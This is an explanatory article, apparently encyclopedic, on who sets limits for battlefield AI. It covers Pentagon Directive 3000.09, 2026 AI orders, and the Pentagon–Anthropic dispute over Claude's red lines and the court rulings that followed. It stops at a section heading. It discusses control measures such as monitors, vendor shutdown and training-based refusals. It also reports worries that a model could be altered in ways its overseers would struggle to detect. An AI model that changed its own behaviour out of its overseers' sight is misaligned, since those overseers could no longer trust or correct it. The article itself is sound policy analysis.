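# Should defence officials and military researchers decide the safeguards on battlefield AI?

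## Who sets the limits on military AI now

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from scheduling repairs to ranking possible targets and steering drones into them. Uses in or close to combat decisions are called battlefield AI, and people disagree over who should set their limits. Some think military commanders, the civilian leaders of defence ministries and their senior weapons researchers should set them, since they know the weapons and are responsible for the results. Others think a limit is a safeguard only if someone other than the AI's user can check it. The disagreement led to an open dispute in the United States in 2026, when the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) clashed with the AI company Anthropic over which uses of its model Anthropic would permit.

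Almost everyone in the dispute wants some limits. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says militaries need rules for AI because they want their weapons to work as intended. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were "in the loop" both times, but the automation had left them with a poor understanding of what the system was doing. A weapon that nobody trusts is also no use to a commander, and after the second incident the US military in effect took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

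A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system within set limits. Six kinds matter here, and they sit in different hands:

- A law. The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians, whatever weapon carries them out.
- A contract term. A developer can sell access to its model on condition that the customer does not use it for, say, mass surveillance.
- A test before fielding. Troops try out a drone against an opponent who jams and deceives it before they take it to war.
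- The model's training. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests.
- A monitor. Staff or software watch a fielded system for signs that its surroundings or its data have drifted away from those of the tests.
- A human approval step. An operator picks the target before a homing missile leaves the rail.

The "best judge" of such limits could mean the person best able to write them, to decide whether a given system meets them, or to check afterwards that users kept to them. Different people do these jobs in road traffic, where a legislature sets the speed limit, a mechanic passes the car, and the police rather than the drivers enforce the limit. The two camps disagree largely about whether war is enough like traffic for the same division to work.

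### The chain of decision

In the United States, all three jobs fall largely to the Department of Defense. Its *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American rule on autonomous weapons, assigns much of this work, and the rest is part of the regular duties of the department's offices.

| Office | Role | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary | Heads the department under the president and sets its policy | Writing |
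| Under secretary for research and engineering, also chief technology officer | Oversees weapons research and the standards for early testing, and votes on autonomous weapons before development | Writing and deciding |
| Commanders | Use the weapons, within the law of war, the rules of engagement and the terms of each weapon's approval | Checking, over their own forces |
| Military lawyers | Review whether a weapon is lawful before the department buys or modifies it | Deciding, on the law only |
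| Testers, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Judge how a weapon performs under realistic conditions, and set standards for collecting data after fielding | Deciding, and some checking |
| Inspector general | Audits and investigates the department from inside | Checking |

The directive applies to the inspector general's office, as it does to the rest of the department, but gives that office no task in reviewing autonomous weapons. An inspector general can still open an audit, but the procedure does not require one.

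### Directive 3000.09

The directive dates from 2012. On January 25, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, approved a rewrite that lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the rewrite imposed no major new limits on the development of such weapons. The directive sets out who must approve a weapon and what they must be satisfied of before approving it, but it does not ban any type of weapon.

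An autonomous weapon system is one that can select targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either singly or as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks but not all tanks of a certain model. So a missile that an operator sends at a particular tank column is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, though the two might carry much the same software.

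The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most for current AI. A language model that sorts intelligence and ranks targets for a headquarters staff does not fire anything itself, so on a plain reading the directive does not govern it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, points out that the Pentagon would have to update its definitions to treat the whole "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right.

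The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This does not require a person to approve every shot. Some weapons need no input after activation, so the judgment can come earlier, when a commander plans the mission and decides where, when and against what to release the weapon. The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the rewritten directive for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also mentions the lack of a clear definition. Some flexibility can be useful, since a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and a drone that hunts vehicles across a valley need different kinds of supervision. But it also lets whoever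 applies the standard decide what it means.

An autonomous weapon needs approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior officer in the armed forces. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who runs purchasing, replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The department's senior research official therefore votes on the design but not on the finished weapon, despite overseeing the developmental testing in between.

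At the first review, the three officials must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment. They must also verify that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further input. The targeting logic and the planned manner of use must account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The design must limit the likelihood and consequences of failure and protect against tampering and hacking. The officials also need to see a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic testing and for following the department's AI ethical principles.

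The second gate requires completed work, not just plans. The developers must have shown that crews can exercise judgment with the actual controls and training, and testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Monitoring must be in place to catch changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

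Neither list includes a number. Confidence in the weapon must be "sufficient", and the glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The research and engineering office oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures may well exist for particular weapons, but the directive does not require anyone to publish them. A working group of lawyers, testers and staff from the Chief Digital and AI Office and the Joint Staff helps the officials at both gates. Every member must be a federal employee or on active duty.

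Four classes of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, of which jamming is the obvious case.

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. All four classes must still go through testing and legal review and follow the ordinary purchasing rules. A variant of an approved weapon needs no new review unless its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. For software that its makers update every few weeks, that phrase determines which updates need a new review.

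In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in the AGORA database of AI laws, adds a section to the US Code on the defence secretary's duty to give notice of such waivers, which is a much weaker check than a veto.

The Pentagon's leaders write the limit, and senior officials in the same department decide whether a weapon meets it. Commanders, the service that owns the weapon and the testers check it afterwards. Outsiders see little of how this works in practice. In 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined a reporter's request to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

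### The January 2026 memorandum

Those officials now decide under orders from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to adopt AI quickly. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force through seven "pace-setting projects", one of which develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely what an AI system does matches what people intend it to do.

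Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. He also told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is one such requirement, but the public text of the memorandum does not mention it and the directive has its own waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the board could set it aside. Still, the under secretary, who votes at the first gate, is now also responsible for removing obstacles, and those two duties will sometimes conflict.

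Hegseth wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a developer's written rules on what customers may do with its model. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services, a deadline that passed on July 8. Such a clause lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's rules forbid it.

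This means the developer can no longer use contract terms as a safeguard. Of the safeguards that remain, only the law is outside the department's control. The department can rewrite its own policies, including Directive 3000.09, and its lawyers will be the first to decide whether a doubtful use is lawful.

The memorandum leaves the secretary to write the limits and ends the developers' share in that job. It shifts decisions about whether a system is fit for use towards the project leaders and the Chief Digital and AI Office, who must make them under time pressure. For later checks, Hegseth asked for monthly progress reports and measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. In the public text, he does not ask for a count of failures or broken limits.

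Writing two months later, Scharre agreed with the strategy's focus on speed but added that AI assurance processes would have to catch up. He called it a fallacy that policies or ethical concerns were holding back adoption, and instead blamed rigid bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. If he is right, the department would gain little speed by loosening its safeguards and could gain most of it by fixing those other problems.

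### The June 2026 presidential order

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump gave much of this policy the force of a presidential order and extended it to the intelligence agencies in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must adopt the most advanced models faster and from several suppliers. They must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system a mission depends on, block its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company has repeatedly violated these policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, with exceptions of at most a year.

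The "any lawful use" clause removes the developer's right to object. The June order goes further by banning a vendor's off-switch, so the developer also has no means of acting on an objection. The ban is understandable, because soldiers who rely on a system in battle cannot have it shut down because a company disapproves. But a developer that detects misuse or a dangerous fault can then only report it to the customer and ask for permission to fix it.

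The order calls for "rigorous" measures of security and function, and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard test methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. These reviewers are outside the Pentagon but in the same administration. Under the order, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Their duties over the use of force come from the law of war and Directive 3000.09. A closing clause, common in such orders, denies private parties any enforceable right under the order, so nobody outside government can sue to make an agency comply with it.

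Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. Within days, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment, and that he sent copies to Emil Michael, the chief technology officer, and to the general in charge of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as pending. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued it since, so the 2023 text may no longer be the current version.

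Some senators want the review in statute because a department that writes its own rule can rewrite it on a deadline. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the review law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require records of how a system selected its targets and a central store of data on failures and near misses, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. If the bill passed, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the review, because the board can waive only requirements that are not set by law. The House committee's version is more limited and defers more to the Pentagon.

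For now, the president sets the policy and the defence secretary writes the limit. The order does not change who decides on particular weapons under the directive. Agency heads must tell two White House advisers each time they grant an exception to a company they would otherwise have to drop. These reports inform the White House about the conduct of suppliers but not of users.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

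Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. The command, under a four-star officer, is to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. It would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct military operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Hegseth complained that purchasing was slow, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

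The Autonomous Warfare Command does not fully exist yet. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project to create it, set the timetable in a November 30 memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to reach initial operation by October 1. A new command of this rank needs authority from Congress, but West and Strasiser write that if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

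The new command matters for safeguards because Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". In American practice, the Army, Navy and other services mostly develop and buy weapons, and the combatant commands fight with them. Under Directive 3000.09, the services likewise design and test an autonomous weapon, arrange its legal review and submit it for approval, and combatant commanders then use it within the terms of that approval. Special Operations Command already both develops weapons and fights with them, and the new command might too. The two approval stages and the officials responsible for them would stay the same. But one headquarters could then build a weapon, test it, submit it for approval and use it in battle, and under the directive that same headquarters would also do much of the checking afterwards.

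The command's Pentagon-approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, "while winning the cost exchange". It does not mention limits, which may fit better in the implementation guidance that West and Strasiser were due to send to the forces by December 4.

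## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute over "any lawful use" began as a contract negotiation between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the large language model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Relations were good until late 2025. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

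Anthropic's usage policy was looser for these customers than for ordinary ones. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even to conduct offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon worked under them for about two years without calling them a security risk.

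### The negotiations

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two red lines.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4 to March 4, and the two exchanged draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On January 15 he added that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.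 He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

According to Amodei, the developer is the better judge of whether Claude can do a job, while the military is the better judge of whether the job needs doing. This division fits Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons fairly well, but it fits the one on surveillance less well, because a developer has no special knowledge of what the law should forbid, and the surveillance line rests partly on a view about that. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

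Meanwhile both sides stated their positions publicly. On January 9 Hegseth issued his AI strategy memorandum, which contained the "any lawful use" order. The same month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" to stop democracies from abusing AI, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Newspapers began to report on the talks, and Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise" in their emails to each other.

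Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, who attended and whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

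The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the Pentagon needs it. Hegseth may have been bargaining, but Lin later counted the contradiction against him. On February 26 Amodei said in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

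### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already relied on it. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints.

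A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote that the company's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' letters. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose this ban.

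Agencies with no part in warfare obeyed Trump's order within days. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced they were dropping Anthropic, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers wrote to ask what the orders meant for them. The company estimated that it would lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

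The negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws and notified the company of each designation in a separate letter. Congress wrote both laws to stop suppliers from corrupting government technology, but worded them differently, and the later rulings depend on the wording.

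| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation from 2010, now in Title 10 of the US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in Title 41 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | A similar list, which also covers someone who might "manipulate" a product |
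| What Hegseth's designation excludes | Anthropic's products and services in national security systems | Anthropic's information technology in Pentagon procurement |
| Where a company can challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the designation under the 2018 law extends to all subcontractors, so a company building software for the Pentagon cannot include Claude in it. The February 27 posts went further than either law allows. Neither law lets a defence secretary stop the housing agency from using Claude, or stop a defence contractor from using it for unrelated business.

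Section 3252 lets the secretary skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor but requires other steps. He must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. He must also tell certain congressional committees which lesser measures he considered and why they would not be enough. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

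Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that the 2018 law gives a company 60 days to take its case to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed there against the designation under that law, and sued in San Francisco over the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin suspended all three on March 26 while she considered the case. In Washington, a three-judge panel declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law.

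### Michael's memorandum

The government's whole rationale for the Section 3252 designation is in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth had announced the result one business day earlier, on Friday, February 27. Under the regulations, the under secretary for intelligence, who was not negotiating with Anthropic, should have made the assessment. Instead, Michael assessed the trustworthiness of a company that was refusing to give way to him in negotiations. He later told the court that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganisation and had the expertise for them. That may be so, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

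Michael's most alarming reason was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed a red line. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In Lin's court, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Michael still told the court on March 17 that such interference was "reasonably likely", but he dropped the claim in a second declaration a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Lin thought Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked it before the designation.

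His second technical reason was stronger. He warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that a new version might contain changes that the Pentagon had not approved and would struggle to detect. A deployed model does not change by itself, so the worry is about new versions. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version on realistic tasks and decide when to deploy it, and that the government had not shown why these tests would miss such changes. She also noted that many software suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. But the government could reasonably worry about the next version without proving that Anthropic had tampered with anything, and the D.C. Circuit gave this worry much more weight than Lin did.

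Two further reasons concerned control over operations. Michael argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this alone met the definition of a supply chain risk. He added that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence of such a demand beyond the usage policy itself. Michael explained that he was referring to a December 4 meeting, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have seen this as a concession, since it made a fixed rule more flexible. Michael's dislike of it is understandable, because having to phone a company for permission during a battle might well be worse for a commander than a fixed rule. But Anthropic openly proposed this as a contract term, and Lin held that Section 3252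 deals with covert acts.

Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The memorandum and the other official records do not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, objected to the operation or had another reason for asking. Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The D.C. Circuit's opinion refers to press reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

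The last reason was publicity. Michael wrote that Anthropic had been "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" while the talks were still private, and that this helped turn a manageable business problem into an unacceptable threat. This was the most damaging passage in the memorandum. The complaint is understandable from a negotiator, but here it was a reason for a government penalty. The First Amendment protects public criticism of the government, and Lin treated the passage as direct evidence of retaliation.

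### How far courts defer to defence officials

Both cases depended partly on deference, a court's practice of accepting an official's judgment instead of deciding the matter itself. The Supreme Court has not been entirely consistent about deference.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny a worker a security clearance. It based the ruling on the president's constitutional responsibilities, and noted that courts have been reluctant to intrude on military and security judgments unless Congress clearly tells them to.

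In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry to the United States from several mostly Muslim countries. It assumed that it could look behind the official explanation, but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to its stated aim. It reasoned that threats are hard to predict and that the executive is better placed than judges to predict them.

By contrast, in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Court refused to uphold a decision on the government's stated reason, which it compared with the record and concluded "seems to have been contrived". The commerce secretary had said that adding a citizenship question to the census would help to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

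*Hawaii* and *Commerce* support different approaches when an official cites national security but the record suggests another motive. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, an essay published before either final ruling, proposes that judges ask what kind of decision the official has made. Under this test, courts should largely accept a Pentagon conclusion that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, because that is an operational judgment within the Pentagon's expertise. If the Pentagon uses a security power to punish a company, the judge should check whether the punishment fits the risk Congress had in mind and whether the record supports the official reason.

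Justice Clarence Thomas made the main objection to this kind of review in his dissent in *Commerce*. He argued that political opponents can always accuse the executive of bad faith, so courts would never stop hearing such claims. Just Security replies that judges routinely compare a stated reason with the record, and that doing so requires no opinion about secret intelligence. That seems right for the ban on Claude at the housing agency, which had no plausible military purpose. The reply is less helpful when the government officially names a supplier a security risk, because that act both keeps the supplier out of military systems, which is an operational decision, and damages it everywhere else.

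### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and found that an injunction against the government was appropriate. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the only remaining factor particular to Anthropic was "trust", and that the government had lost trust in the company largely because Anthropic had criticised it in public.

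To show retaliation, Anthropic had to prove that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Lin relied on the language of the posts and the memorandum, and on the timing. The red lines were about two years old, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The government then had to show that it would have done the same thing anyway. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. But in a filing from about the same time, they also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic the penalties, which made it hard to attribute them to the refusal.

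She also found that the government had violated the company's right to due process by imposing the penalties without notice or a chance to reply, and had shown no emergency that would excuse this. She held that a contractor who openly insists on its terms is not an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system under Section 3252. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

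Lin wrote that courts owe the government deference on national security, but that even "maximum deference" could not help when officials had no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. She also cited *Commerce* on contrived reasons. She pointed to the rushed memorandum, the shifting explanations, Michael's "very close" email, and the government's later interest in working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, including for cybersecurity. Officials who feared that a company would sabotage its software would have been unlikely to want more of it. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

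Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. She also said the Pentagon may choose another supplier whenever it likes, so the ruling gives developers no right to sell to the Pentagon on their own terms.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. His point about the Pentagon's need for reliable tools is fair, but it supports dropping Anthropic as a supplier much more strongly than it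 supports the order to contractors or the ban at civilian agencies.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was considering only the designation under the 2018 law. In April, the panel refused to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The panel admitted that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". The law firm Jones Walker reported that the panel asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Lin had concentrated on what the company could do after delivery.

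Outside briefs overwhelmingly favoured Anthropic, including briefs from former service secretaries and from Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges at the May hearing that a government unhappy with a product can simply decline to buy it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

On September 25 the panel ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

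Katsas's legal argument starts from the 2018 law's words "any person" and "manipulate". In the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he reads the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny the customer some of its functions, whatever the motive. He does not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but writes that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can deny those tasks to the Pentagon as effectively as a saboteur could.

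Katsas dealt in the same way with Anthropic's evidence that it has no remote "kill switch". Anthropic does not need one, because it shapes each new version through training before the Pentagon receives it. The Pentagon could in theory keep the version it has already tested, but Katsas wrote that it cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". That is a persuasive description of the Pentagon's position, especially given Hegseth's hurry to adopt new models, but it does not show that the Pentagon's tests would miss a harmful change, which was Lin's point about the same risk.

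The majority held that Hegseth did not have to look harder for a lesser measure. He could have examined each contractor's use of Claude separately, but he was entitled to prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense. The judges held that any failure to give Anthropic early notice was harmless, since the Pentagon sent Anthropic its materials on March 19, received a response and refused on June 3 to reconsider. They accepted that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company before hearing from it.

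Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its views on regulation. The majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

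Katsas has a good textual point, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, when it already had a law that covered only "an adversary". Henderson has the stronger point about consequences. Most software comes with limits on what the buyer may do with it, and any of those limits would seem to "deny" the buyer some function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, criticises the ruling for leaving contractors unsure of what now counts as a supply chain risk. A secretary must still find that a limit creates a national-security risk before excluding anyone, but that will not be difficult after this ruling.

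### Why both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, the older of the two laws. Anthropic can fall under the 2018 law without falling under Section 3252, because a contractor that openly restricts its product may be a person who manipulates it without being an adversary who subverts it. Neither court has to follow the other, since Congress sent challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, while any appeal from Lin's court goes to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco.

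The findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin decided that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon was responding to a refused contract term. Both drew on Michael's reasoning and on the same few days of events. The courts differ partly because Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which went well beyond anything the contract dispute could explain. The D.C. Circuit was judging only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. By the test in the Just Security essay, that exclusion is much closer to an operational judgment, and each court gave roughly the deference the test suggests. But Lin also found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation, which concerned Pentagon systems too, so the courts disagree on that point.

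For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

Neither court decided whether the red lines were wise. Lin did not need to know whether Claude is reliable enough to steer a weapon, because she was deciding why officials had acted and whether the law allowed it. Katsas left it to the secretary to weigh the risks and did not judge whether the secretary had weighed them well. The September decision therefore does not prove that the Pentagon was right about autonomous weapons, nor does the August one prove that Anthropic was.

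On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the other lawsuit, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

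## The case for leaving the limits to commanders and defence researchers

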